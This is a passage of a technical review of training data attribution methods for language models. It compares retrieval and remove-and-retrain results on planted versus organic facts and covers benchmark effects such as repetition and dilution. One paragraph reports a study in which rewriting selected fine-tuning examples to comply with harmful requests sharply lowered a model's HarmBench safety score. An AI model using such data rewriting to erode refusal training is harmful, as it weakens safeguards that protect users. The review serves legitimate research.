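| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.120 | 0.256 | 0.790 | 0.231 | 0.559 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.466 | 0.113 | 0.353 | 0.768 | 0.111 | 0.657 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.493 | 0.226 | 0.267 | 0.836 | 0.350 | 0.486 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.174 | 0.326 | 0.772 | 0.273 | 0.499 |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.116 | 0.356 | 0.765 | 0.129 | 0.636 |
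| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.132 | 0.333 | 0.766 | 0.197 | 0.569 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | | | |
| BM25 | 0.236 | 0.858 | −0.622 | 0.683 | 0.797 | −0.114 |
| Representation similarity | 0.552 | 0.450 | 0.102 | 0.758 | 0.547 | 0.211 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.465 | 0.049 | 0.416 | 0.786 | 0.032 | 0.754 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.584 | 0.129 | 0.455 | 0.839 | 0.265 | 0.574 |
| LESS | 0.573 | 0.165 | 0.408 | 0.807 | 0.317 | 0.490 |
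| DataInf | 0.475 | 0.049 | 0.426 | 0.785 | 0.032 | 0.753 |
| EK-FAC | 0.485 | 0.087 | 0.398 | 0.881 | 0.083 | 0.798 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | | |
| BM25 | 0.313 | 0.866 | −0.553 | 0.826 | 0.850 | −0.024 |
| Representation similarity | 0.625 | 0.370 | 0.255 | 0.965 | 0.500 | 0.465 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.226 | 0.013 | 0.213 | 0.303 | 0.010 | 0.293 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.626 | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.970 | 0.465 | 0.505 |
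| LESS | 0.491 | 0.036 | 0.455 | 0.991 | 0.010 | 0.981 |

Every method that uses the model does worse on organic facts, on all three models and both measures. The drops are close in size to those in the first paired test, where cosine-based TracIn lost 0.51 in MRR. Grad-Sim, the most similar method in this test, loses between 0.49 and 0.57. BM25 lost 0.10 in the first test and changes by at most about 0.1 in this one, in either direction.

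The ranking of methods by gap varies with the model and the metric. In MRR, the three methods that don't correct for gradient length (Grad-Dot, DataInf and EK-FAC) lose the most on both of the smaller models. In Recall@50, Grad-Sim has the largest gap on Llama-3.2-1B but one of the smallest on Pythia-1B. On Llama-3.1-8B, Grad-Dot appears to lose the least, but only because its score on planted facts was already so low that it could not fall much further.

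Dividing each method's organic score by its planted score removes this floor effect and makes the ranking of methods more consistent. Grad-Dot and DataInf have the lowest ratios on both smaller models and both measures, followed by EK-FAC. In MRR on Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the organic score is 4% of the planted score for Grad-Dot and DataInf, 9% for EK-FAC, 32% for Grad-Sim, 39% for LESS and 72% for representation similarity.

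Gradient length probably explains much of this. Grad-Dot and Grad-Sim use the same gradients, but Grad-Sim divides by their length. On Llama-3.1-8B, that change alone raises MRR from 0.303 to 0.970 on planted facts and from 0.010 to 0.465 on organic ones. Encyclopedia sentences vary more in length and content than short prompts, and their gradients may vary more in length too, which would make uncorrected gradient length a bigger problem on organic facts.

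The largest gap in the table, 0.981 for LESS on Llama-3.1-8B, deserves little weight because it more likely reflects a numerical or technical fault than a general inability of LESS to trace organic facts. LESS scored an MRR of about 0.01 on the real facts, which is the expected score for a random ordering with ten proponents among 6,708 documents. Grad-Sim, which differs from LESS mainly in that it doesn't rescale or compress the gradients, reached 0.465 on the same queries.

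Smaller differences may be noise. An average over 30 queries, each scoring between 0 and 1, can have a standard error of up to about 0.09. On planted facts, many queries also share the same altered entity and therefore the same proponents, so they are not independent. BM25 searches the same 6,708 documents for every model, yet its MRR on organic facts ranges from 0.680 to 0.850 because each model has its own list of queries. Differences of that size between models may therefore come from the queries alone. Drops of 0.5 or more are too large to explain this way.

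### Why BM25 moves the other way

BM25's Recall@50 on Llama-3.2-1B rises from 0.236 on planted facts to 0.858 on organic ones, while its MRR rises only from 0.683 to 0.797. Most of this discrepancy comes from the number of proponents per query. Planted queries have about 62 proponents each, so a recall of 0.236 means BM25 put around 15 of them in its top 50. Organic queries have ten each, and BM25 found between eight and nine. It therefore returned more correct documents on planted facts, but a smaller share of the proponents.

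The ceiling on recall also lowers the planted scores. Recall@50 cannot exceed about 0.81 for a planted query with 62 proponents, whereas it can reach 1 for an organic query with ten. Dividing by the ceiling raises Grad-Sim's planted recall on Llama-3.2-1B from 0.584 to 0.72 and widens its gap from 0.455 to 0.59. BM25's gap shrinks slightly, from −0.622 to −0.57.

Recall@50 thus favours organic facts, while MRR favours planted ones, because they have more proponents and so more chances of an early hit. The model-based methods do worse on organic facts by both measures, so the difference in the number of proponents cannot be the main cause of their gap. Whether BM25 does better on organic or planted facts depends on the measure and the model.

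Jiao and colleagues attribute BM25's weakness on planted facts to the altered entities, which they say break the word overlap between queries and sources. But the alteration cannot do this by itself. The Ferrero query and the caciocavallo example share the word "Canada" after the change, just as they would have shared "Italy" before it. Their overlap is low because the query is about a man's death and its proponents are about the origin of a cheese.

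BM25's behaviour is consistent with this explanation. If the search included the answer, a match on "Canada" would often put one correct example near the top of the list. The remaining words, such as "life ended in", would match prompts about other people who died in other places, and these would push the other proponents down. The invented facts in FTRACE also support this explanation. Their proponents do state the queried fact, and BM25 traced these facts well, so planting a fact does not in itself make a word search fail.

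On planted facts, Grad-Sim is the only attribution method that beats both BM25 and representation similarity on every model and measure. On Llama-3.1-8B, its lead over representation similarity is just 0.001 in recall and 0.005 in MRR, and Grad-Dot is the worst method. The claim that attribution methods consistently beat the simpler baselines on planted facts is therefore also too broad. The reversal between the two sets of facts is mainly in how attribution methods compare with BM25.

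### What counts as a source

The gap also depends on which documents the researchers mark as correct. PerAsperaAd describes the proponents of a planted fact as supporting examples, "particularly those with counterfactually corrupted labels". This description doesn't specify how the scoring matches an example to a query. Every altered example contains both its true and its false entity, so at least three matching rules are possible.

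1. The proponents might be the examples altered in the same way as the query, from Italy to Canada. There would be about 62 of them, with the ceiling on Recall@50 near 0.81.
2. They might be all examples altered to the query's answer, including those changed from Australia to Canada. The three wrong answers that each replace two entities would then have about 124 proponents, and the average ceiling would fall to roughly 0.7.
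3. They might include the unaltered examples about Italy as well. Every query would then have about 124 proponents and a ceiling near 0.4.

Most methods have published scores above 0.4, and the best reaches 0.626, so the rule that includes unaltered examples is ruled out. The scores are compatible with either of the other two rules.

Under both of those rules, all proponents of a query share its answer, so any method that recognises shared answers gets credit. DATE-LM has no counterpart to FTRACE's same-answer baseline. If every training example with the answer "Canada" were a proponent, such a baseline would have an MRR of 1 and a Recall@50 of 0.81. If only half of them were, ranking those examples in random order would give an MRR of about 0.7 and a recall of 0.4. The gradient methods on the two smaller models scored between 0.77 and 0.88 in MRR and between 0.47 and 0.58 in recall, within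 the range that answer matching alone could produce.

The overlap between answers and causes is partly legitimate, because the examples with "Canada" in them did teach the model to say "Canada", and a method that returns them has found the right documents. But the test cannot distinguish a method that detected their influence from one that only matched the answer. "Quarterback" and "goaltender" would be more informative because each replaces the other. Some training examples contain "quarterback" because they were altered, and others because it is true. For a query with the false answer, a method that tracks influence should rank the altered examples higher, while answer matching would mix the two.

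On organic facts, shared answers help less and the labels are less reliable. In an example on the card by PerAsperaAd, the model has to supply only the missing word "Algeria" in a sentence about the countries where people speak Berber languages. Of the sentence's 15 fact labels, 14 are for a border between two of the countries, though the sentence doesn't mention borders. Four of those 14 don't involve Algeria. "Shares border with" is also one of the relations whose labels the crowd workers mostly rejected.

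Such labels again favour BM25, because the sentence names both countries without stating the fact. Jiao and colleagues themselves argue that FTRACE's rankings understate attribution methods, partly because removing the documents chosen by one gradient method changed the models' answers more than removing BM25's choices did. The organic scores therefore reflect both a real weakness at retrieving relevant text and errors in the definition of relevant text.

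DATE-LM's data would support a closer comparison. The unaltered half of each entity's examples comes from the same prompts as the altered half, with the same wording and in roughly equal numbers. A researcher could query the held-back prompts that a model correctly answers with "Italy" and count the unaltered Italy examples as proponents. The text, number of proponents and word overlap would then be almost the same for altered and true facts. The model's earlier exposure to the true answers, one of the suspected causes of the gap, would still differ. Jiao and colleagues did not run this comparison, and their two sets of scores cannot replace it, because moving from altered to organic facts also changes the task from tracing a habit to tracing a statement.

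### Whether the methods agree with one another

If the methods ranked documents in nearly the same order, we could learn something about all of them by testing one on planted facts. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured this agreement in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five tasks and had every method score 1,000 randomly chosen documents for each of the 35 combinations.

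One task concerns facts and comes from DATE-LM. Schoenegger and Roth call it "ftrace", the name of the organic set, but describe it as a benchmark with altered documents, which fits the planted set. The task is probably the organic one, because their notes mention queries where the missing word is a pronoun, which fits encyclopedia sentences with blanks better than a list of altered countries and companies.

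The simplest measure used is the rank correlation between two methods' scores for the same query. A more lenient measure is how often one method's scores correctly predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same family. Among pairs of methods from different families, only those pairing word overlap with text embeddings exceeded 65%. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding methods was negligible.

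This grouping by family held across tasks. Schoenegger and Roth built a similarity tree for each combination of task and model, and the average correlation between trees was 0.71 to 0.80, depending on the measure of agreement. They call agreement across families task-dependent in their summary, but their statistical analysis found that changing the task or the model had only a small effect. Agreement did vary by task for a few pairs of methods. For example, two gradient methods, one adjusted for the optimiser and one for curvature, predicted each other's preferences 11 to 20 percentage points less well on general instruction data than on the other tasks.

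The near-identical planted scores of Grad-Sim and representation similarity on Llama-3.1-8B thus do not show that the two methods work alike. They could find different proponents, or the same ones for different reasons, and then fail on different organic facts. However, Schoenegger and Roth did not measure accuracy, and most of 1,000 random documents are irrelevant to a given fact, so two methods could order the irrelevant documents differently and still rank the same proponents first.

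Their comparison of individual rankings is more relevant to the problem of shared answers. For each pair among four methods, they examined the five nearest documents in one case of high agreement and one of low agreement. On the fact task, the documents nearest by gradient often had the same type of answer as the query, even when the texts had little else in common. In the case where gradients and BM25 agreed most, the two lists shared one document out of five, and most documents in each list had the query's type of answer. We would expect this if gradient methods respond strongly to the answer, but the evidence is a handful of cases on Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model that had barely learned the task. It scored 9.9 out of 100 on held-out facts, against 61.8 for the best of the seven models.

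## Whether the gap remains when documents are removed and the model is retrained

The retrieval scores so far for organic facts count a document as correct only if it is labelled as stating the fact. A method can score badly on this measure and still find the documents the model learned from. To check, researchers delete a method's top-ranked documents, retrain the model and measure how much of the fact it has lost. When Jiao and colleagues did this for real facts, deleting LESS's choices caused a greater loss than deleting BM25's on all three of their models, even though BM25 had found far more of the labelled sources. Small samples and missing controls make it much harder to say how large a difference remains between planted and organic facts.

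### Stating a fact and teaching it

A document can state a fact without having taught it to the model, for example when the model already knew the fact from pretraining. A retrieval test still counts a low rank for that document as an error, because the document is labeled as a correct result.

A document can also teach a fact without stating it. Park and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A model that reads that the largest pyramid is in Giza, and elsewhere that Giza is in Egypt, can name the country with the largest pyramid. A model can also learn a pattern of language, so that a sentence calling a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" helps it call a person from Korea "Korean". FTRACE would not count any of these sentences as proponents of the fact the model learns.

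There is some evidence that gradient methods do return such documents. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data to check whether highly ranked examples were relevant to the model's output. On average they were, but they did not always have the target property. Both the share of relevant examples and how they were relevant differed between factual knowledge and linguistic phenomena.

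Someone who wants evidence for a model's answer needs a text that states it, which an ordinary search engine may be able to find. A developer who wants the model to forget the answer needs instead to find the texts that caused the model to give it, a task Park and colleagues call behavior tracing.

Labels for planted facts, including the altered facts in DATE-LM, match the documents that taught the model those facts fairly closely, while labels for organic facts are based only on which sentences state the fact. If the documents that state a fact differ from those that taught it, scores therefore fall mainly on organic facts, and the accuracy gap widens.

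### How the test works

The remove-and-retrain test has six steps:

1. Fine-tune a model and choose queries that it answers correctly afterwards but not before.
2. Rank the training documents for each query with an attribution method.
3. Delete the documents at the top of each ranking, for example the first ten.
4. Return to the model as it was before fine-tuning and repeat the same training on the remaining documents.
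5. Put the same queries to the retrained model and record how many it still answers in the same way.
6. Compare the result with models retrained after no deletion and after deletion of the same number of random documents.

The last step matters because training involves chance. A random seed fixes choices such as the order of the examples, so a different seed gives a slightly different model. Yu and colleagues took 50 organic facts that one fine-tuned model knew and retrained the model with eight new seeds, without deleting anything. The retrained models answered between 80% and 92% of the queries correctly, averaging 86%. The original model had evidently got some of the 50 right by luck. Anyone who used its 100% as the baseline would blame the deletion for an average loss of 14 percentage points that occurs even when nothing is deleted.

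A small drop in accuracy after deletion and retraining does not prove that the method chose the wrong documents. If sixty sentences state a fact and the method finds ten of them, the model may relearn the fact from the other fifty. A large drop can also mislead, because deleting text that supports many facts will lower accuracy on all of them, including the queried one. Researchers can detect this by measuring accuracy on other facts.

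The test also takes a lot of computing time, because every set of deleted documents needs its own training run. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 documents took Jiao and colleagues about 4 hours on one graphics processor for a model with one billion parameters, and about 24 hours for one with eight billion. Testing five methods with eight seeds each on the larger model would take 960 hours, or 40 days on a single processor, before any controls. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call the test intractable in most practical settings for models trained from scratch.

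### TRAK's choices and the labelled sources

Park and colleagues ran the test on FTRACE's organic facts in 2023, using a 300-million-parameter version of mT5. TRAK had an MRR of 0.42 at finding labelled proponents, above TracIn's 0.09 but below BM25's 0.77. They then picked 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning and made three reduced training sets. The first left out the 500 documents that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, the second left out BM25's top 500 for each fact, and the third left out every labelled proponent. They averaged the results over eight retrained models.

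| Documents removed | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 per fact | 17,914 | 34 points |
| BM25's top 500 per fact | 18,146 | 10 points |
| All labelled proponents | 10,780 | 12 points |

The model still answered 88% of the queries when retrained without any of the labelled sources. Park and colleagues suggest that the labels may contain errors, and that the model may combine facts and learn from the form of sentences as well as their content. They doubt that label errors alone could explain such a large difference. They consider TRAK's low retrieval score an artefact of the benchmark rather than a flaw in TRAK.

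The experiment had no random deletion for comparison, and it measured the falls from an assumed 100%. If the 14-point loss that Yu and colleagues found also applied here, deleting TRAK's choices would account for a fall of about 20 points and the other two deletions for none. TRAK's lead over BM25 would be 24 points with or without that adjustment.

That lead disappeared when Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same number of deletions for every method and measured each fall against models retrained on the full data. The table gives their results for 11,522 deleted documents, with each method used as published.

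| Ranking | Share of each fact's proponents removed | Fall on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts with the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 points | 10.9 points |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 points | 2.4 points |
| Labelled proponents | 100% | 9 points | 1.1 points |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 points | 4.2 points |
| Grad-Dot | 8% | 7 points | 3.1 points |

Removing the documents TRAK selects and retraining now hurts the model less than removing those BM25 selects, although changing the loss used for TRAK's gradients increases the drop in performance to 40 points. TRAK's result is probably weaker partly because Yu and colleagues computed it from a single model, while the 2023 experiment averaged over ten. They also deleted fewer documents and left formatting symbols out of the gradients.

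The broader point still holds, but the evidence for it now comes from EK-FAC. The documents EK-FAC selected included less than a quarter as many of the labelled proponents as BM25's, yet removing them did twice the damage. The difference was larger with 5,000 deletions, at 25 points for EK-FAC and 5 for BM25.

Deleting the documents EK-FAC selected also lowered accuracy on other facts with the same relations by about 11 points, probably because some of those documents teach the usual form of an answer, such as naming an instrument after "plays". Subtracting this wider loss leaves a drop of about 19 points for EK-FAC and 13 for BM25. BM25's figure comes from three retrained models and has a standard error of 5 points, so the remaining difference between the two methods could be noise.

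### Retraining on real and altered facts

These experiments cover only organic facts, but Jiao and colleagues retrained their models for both altered and real facts. For altered facts, they deleted the ten documents that each method ranked highest for each altered entity, at most 200 of the 5,473 in the training set. For real facts, they deleted the top ten documents chosen by BM25, representation similarity or LESS.

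The table shows how often the retrained models still gave the original answer. For altered facts, this is the counterfactual rate, the share of answers that match the planted wrong entity. For real facts, it is the factual rate, the share of correct answers. A lower rate means that deleting the documents removed more of what the model had learned.

| Method | Altered, Pythia-1B | Altered, Llama-3.2-1B | Altered, Llama-3.1-8B | Real, Pythia-1B | Real, Llama-3.2-1B | Real, Llama-3.1-8B |
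|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.179 | 0.222 | 0.273 | 0.493 | 0.357 | 0.393 |
| Representation similarity | 0.133 | 0.283 | 0.202 | 0.573 | 0.357 | 0.400 |
| LESS | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.304 | 0.293 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.010 | – | – | – |
| Grad-Dot | 0.170 | 0.241 | 0.325 | – | – | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.155 | 0.148 | – | – | – | – |
| DataInf | 0.155 | 0.194 | – | – | – | – |

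The most striking result is the rate of 0.010 for Grad-Sim on Llama-3.1-8B, which means the model gave the planted answer to only about one of the 115 queries after the deletion. Representation similarity had almost the same retrieval scores on these facts, yet deleting its choices left a rate of 0.202. The two methods probably put different documents in their top tens. Even so, the 0.010 rate is surprising, because each entity has about 62 altered examples and deleting ten leaves more than four-fifths of them in place. The experiment needs repeating with other seeds, because the published rates average five rounds of answers after retraining, which reduces the effect of random variation in the answers but not in the training.

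On altered facts, removing the documents chosen by methods with better retrieval scores generally caused a larger drop. The rank correlation between Recall@50 and the size of the drop is 0.72 on Pythia-1B, 0.58 on Llama-3.2-1B and 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, where only five methods were run. On real facts, BM25 had much better retrieval scores than LESS, but removing the documents LESS chose always left a lower factual rate. We would expect this if the labels on altered facts mark documents that cause the model to produce the fact, while those on real facts mark documents that state it.

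However, LESS's lead on real facts is small, at about four queries out of 30 on Pythia-1B and three out of 30 on Llama-3.1-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, its MRR on real facts was also no better than a random ordering's. LESS may have chosen influential documents that had no labels. Alternatively, deleting ten random documents might do as much damage as deleting BM25's top ten, and Jiao and colleagues report no random deletion that would rule this out.

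They report no retraining on the full data either. The queries were chosen because the original model always answered them the same way, so the rates start at about 1 and would fall somewhat with any new seed, even if no documents were removed. On Llama-3.2-1B this could explain much of the drop. The original model gave the planted answer to 13.6% of all held-back prompts, and the retrained models gave it to between 10% and 28% of the chosen prompts. A new seed that spread the planted answers over different prompts would produce a similar rate. On Llama-3.1-8B the original figure was 43.6%, and every rate after deletion is lower, so the deletions there probably had an effect.

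### How much of the retrieval gap survives

If every query scores 1 before deletion, the loss from deletion is one minus the rate in the table. The removal gap is the loss on altered facts minus the loss on real facts, and it can be reported alongside the accuracy gap in MRR.

| Model and method | Accuracy gap in MRR | Removal gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-1B** | | |
| BM25 | 0.091 | 0.314 |
| Representation similarity | 0.559 | 0.440 |
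| LESS | 0.499 | 0.243 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | |
| BM25 | −0.114 | 0.135 |
| Representation similarity | 0.211 | 0.074 |
| LESS | 0.490 | 0.156 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | |
| BM25 | −0.024 | 0.120 |
| Representation similarity | 0.465 | 0.198 |
| LESS | 0.981 | 0.063 |

At face value, LESS keeps 49% of its gap on Pythia-1B, 32% on Llama-3.2-1B and 6% on Llama-3.1-8B. But BM25, which had almost no gap in MRR, has one about as large as LESS's after retraining. BM25 doesn't use the model, so its gap suggests real facts are harder to remove than altered ones, whichever method picks the documents.

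Subtracting BM25's gap from another method's gap gives a rough estimate of how much of that gap is specific to the method. For LESS, this excess was 0.41, 0.60 and 1.01 in MRR on the three models, in the order of the table. After deletion and retraining, it was effectively zero (−0.07, 0.02 and −0.06). For representation similarity, the excess fell from 0.47, 0.33 and 0.49 to 0.13, −0.06 and 0.08. There are no figures for the other gradient methods because LESS was the only one Jiao and colleagues used when retraining on real facts.

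The removal gap is less trustworthy than these comparisons between methods, because the factual and counterfactual rates are not on the same scale. A model trained without the altered examples almost never gives the planted answer, so a perfect deletion would bring the counterfactual rate close to zero. The factual rate may have a much higher floor, because deleting fine-tuning data cannot remove a fact the model learned before fine-tuning.

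The deletions could also remove different shares of the evidence. Ten documents are at most a sixth of the sources for an altered entity, but they could be all the labelled sources for a real fact. This would make real facts easier to remove, while prior knowledge has the opposite effect.

A fairer measure would divide the loss that a deletion causes by the largest loss that any deletion could cause:

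$$\text{share removed} = \frac{r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{deleted}}}{r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{none}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{full}}$ is the rate after retraining on all the data, $r_{\text{deleted}}$ is the rate after the deletion, and $r_{\text{none}}$ is the rate when the fine-tuning data contains no sources. Suppose $r_{\text{full}}$ is 0.85 for both kinds of fact and $r_{\text{none}}$ is 0.02 for altered facts. On Llama-3.1-8B, LESS would then have removed (0.85 − 0.230)/0.83, or 75%, of what the model learned about altered facts. If the model knew none of the real facts before fine-tuning, the share for real facts would be 66%. If it already knew a quarter of them, the share would be 93%, and the gap would reverse. These starting values are assumptions, but they show that the published rates are not enough to determine whether LESS traces altered facts better than real ones.

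### Deletion compared with random choice

Newer retraining experiments add little direct evidence about facts. Berdoz and colleagues briefly train one copy of a model towards an output it generated and another copy away from it, then rank training texts by how much their loss differs between the two copies. Deleting the top-ranked texts and retraining raised the loss on that output more than deleting the texts ranked highest by BM25, TrackStar or a text-embedding model. However, they ran this test on only four generated passages of literary prose. For sentences generated from encyclopedia text, they replaced retraining with one extra training step on the chosen documents, which requires less compute.

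Other evidence suggests that deleting documents rated as influential may have no more effect than deleting random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how fine-tuning teaches models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen or weaken this behaviour, then either deleted those examples or doubled their weight. They compared the results with matched random selections and kept the order of the training data fixed. Across four open models, the effects were weak and unstable, and some went in the wrong direction. They cite earlier studies that also found little advantage over random selection.

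A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, gave a similar result. On the HarmBench benchmark, where higher scores are better, the ordinary model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that should most support refusal lowered this to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Random deletion also hurt performance more on four other safety benchmarks.

These results weaken any claim that a fall in score after deletion validates an attribution method, especially where nobody ran a random control. They apply less directly to facts, because a rarely mentioned fact has few sources, whereas thousands of examples can teach a general habit such as refusal, so deleting a small share of them may change little. The 30-point fall for EK-FAC on FTRACE is also hard to attribute to random loss of data, since deleting the same number of documents chosen by BM25 caused a fall half as large.

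Luo and colleagues also found that the selected examples can matter even when a deletion test fails. When they rewrote the responses in the same examples to comply with harmful requests, the HarmBench score fell to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when they rewrote random examples. The equivalent test for an organic fact would be to change the answer in the top-ranked documents and see whether the retrained model gives the new answer. This should work even when many other documents state the true answer, if the changed documents carry enough weight in training.

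## How repetition and look-alike text lower accuracy on planted facts

The paired sets differ in many ways. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers can plant every fact and make the text more like ordinary text one property at a time. In the most thorough experiment of this kind, spreading each fact over more documents cut the recall of the best gradient methods by a third or more. Adding short texts that resemble the query cut recall to close to zero, though much of that drop may come from the length of the added texts rather than their wording.

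### Invented functions and routing rules

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to change one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on two types of invented fact. For each version of the data, they trained three models that differed only in the order of the documents.

The first type of fact concerns a function that returns the same answer for every number. The researchers added new words to the model's vocabulary for the function names and the answers, so these words cannot have appeared in its earlier training data. If we call one function f7 and its answer v7, the fact is that f7 always returns v7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents, each about 140 words long, in seven genres such as a beginner's tutorial, a cheat sheet and an annotated software test. The queries take the form "The output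 of f7(67) is". No document about f7 contains the phrase "the output of" or uses an input between 1 and 100, so a query and its sources share little except the names.

The second type is a rule for sorting everyday objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. For example, one rule sends luggage to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise, whether or not it is torn, locked or heavy. Each document words the rule differently and lists eight worked cases. The query describes an object with a new noun and a new combination of properties, such as a torn, heavy, unlocked valise with a red strap.

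The benchmark varies the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and the number of facts from 25 to 100. For the functions, it can also include one distractor for each fact document. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g7(12) is v7", that copies the query's wording and ends in the query's answer but is about a different function.

The measure is Recall@N, which is Recall@k with k set to the number of documents that state each fact. A perfect ranking always scores 1. With 50 facts and no distractors, a random ranking scores 0.02, however many documents state each fact. Recall@N therefore avoids the ceiling that made recall hard to compare in the paired tests.

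### More documents per fact

The table gives Recall@N for the functions, with 50 facts and no distractors. TRAK appears twice because Yu and colleagues tried two sizes for its compressed gradients.

| Method | 1 document | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
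| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TracIn, cosine version | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK has the largest drop, from 0.88 to 0.07, but much of it comes from compression. With the larger size, TRAK still finds half the sources at 50 documents per fact. EK-FAC loses about a third of its recall between 1 and 50 documents per fact.

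Yu and colleagues conclude that repetition consistently lowers accuracy. Their figures support this for TRAK and EK-FAC, which could find a single source reasonably well. But Grad-Sim and the cosine version of TracIn, which were poor at finding a single source, did somewhat better when there was more than one.

Adding documents also reduces how often the model trains on each one. Every model trained for about 1,000 steps, which meant 200 passes over a single document but only four over each of 50. Each fact therefore appeared about 200 times in training, regardless of how many documents stated it. When 50 documents share the credit for a fact, each one's contribution may be too small to distinguish from noise in the scores. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of having more documents from the effect of repeating each one less often.

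For most methods, the number of facts made less difference than repetition did. With ten documents per fact, going from 25 to 100 facts left Grad-Dot, a close relative of Grad-Sim, at about 0.12 and lowered TRAK, at the smaller size, from 0.32 to 0.16. EK-FAC was an exception, which the general conclusion leaves out. It scored 0.62 with 25 facts, 0.67 with 50 and 0.22 with 100, a larger drop than repetition caused.

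On the routing rules, no gradient method did well at any number of documents. EK-FAC did best, but its score peaked at 0.32 with ten documents per rule and fell to 0.12 with 50. The models had learned the rules, since their accuracy on new objects rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with 50. One likely reason is that every document mentions both Cedar and Birch, so a method cannot find the sources by matching the answer. In DATE-LM, by contrast, answer matching alone could have produced the gradient methods' scores on the two smaller models.

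BM25 also scored 1.00 on the rules, because each rule has its own set of property words and the query repeats them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that future tests need facts that are harder to find with a word search.

### Distractors and the dilution of informative words

Adding distractors lowered EK-FAC's recall, averaged over the five document counts, from 0.59 to 0.06. TRAK fell to nearly zero at both sizes, and no other gradient method averaged more than 0.15. Representation similarity scored zero and ranked the distractor above the source in almost every comparison. BM25 still scored 1.00 with one document per fact and 0.89 with 50.

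A method that only matched answers would do better than this. It would rank the documents containing v7 in random order, and because half of them are sources and half are distractors, its recall would be 0.5. The gradient methods ranked a source above a distractor with the same answer only 30% to 50% of the time.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to what they call dilution. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a gradient method scores a document by averaging its tokens' scores. Only a few tokens in a document may contain evidence for the fact, and averaging mixes their scores with those of many tokens that do not. The following made-up example has three documents.

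| Document | Token scores | Average | Sum | Average of the top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, 240 tokens | Four at 3, the rest at 0 | 0.05 | 12 | 3 |
| Unrelated document, 240 tokens | All at 0.06 | 0.06 | 14.4 | 0.06 |
| Distractor, 12 tokens | One at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.25 |

The source has by far the strongest evidence but ranks last by average score. The unrelated document ranks above it because of many tiny, meaningless scores, and the distractor ranks above it because its one moderately high score is divided by 12 instead of 240. Summing the scores puts the source above the distractor but not above the unrelated document. Averaging only the top four scores puts the source first.

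The lengths in this example are close to those in the benchmark, where distractors have about 12 tokens and fact documents about 240. When Yu and colleagues summed EK-FAC's token scores instead of averaging them, its recall with distractors rose from 0.06 to 0.44. Without distractors, recall was 0.59 either way. The distractors lowered recall by 0.53 under averaging but only 0.15 under summing. Summing favours long documents, which here are the correct sources, so the drop caused by the misleading wording alone probably lies between the two figures. A test with distractors as long as the fact documents would have shown how large that drop is.

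Another reason TRAK failed is that its last step multiplies each document's score by a factor that is larger when the model predicts the document badly. The factor was about 0.2 for distractors and less than 0.01 for fact documents, which the model had memorised, so this step alone favoured distractors by roughly twenty to one.

Dilution explains EK-FAC's errors better than those of the other methods. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised EK-FAC's recall to 0.89 without distractors and 0.87 with them. Every other method that allows token scores stayed at 0.22 or below until the researchers also changed the loss. In Grad-Dot's rankings, the answer token was hardly more common among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens than elsewhere in the document, so there was little high-scoring evidence for averaging to hide. Dilution alone also can't explain the effect of repetition,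 because the documents are about equally long no matter how many of them state a fact.

Some of the credit assigned to the distractors may also be correct. A line such as "The output of g7(12) is v7" trains the model to produce v7 after almost exactly the query's wording. Models trained without distractors answered every query correctly once each fact had five documents, so the distractors aren't necessary. But a model trained on both kinds of text may have learned from both, and Yu and colleagues did not test this by deleting the highest-ranked distractors and retraining.

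Fine-tuning also damaged the models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the original model answered 49.5% of the questions correctly. A model trained on the functions scored 31.5%, and one trained on the functions with distractors scored 19.7%. This damage, rather than the difficulty of the text, could explain some of the lost recall.

### Invented articles that are harder to find by their words

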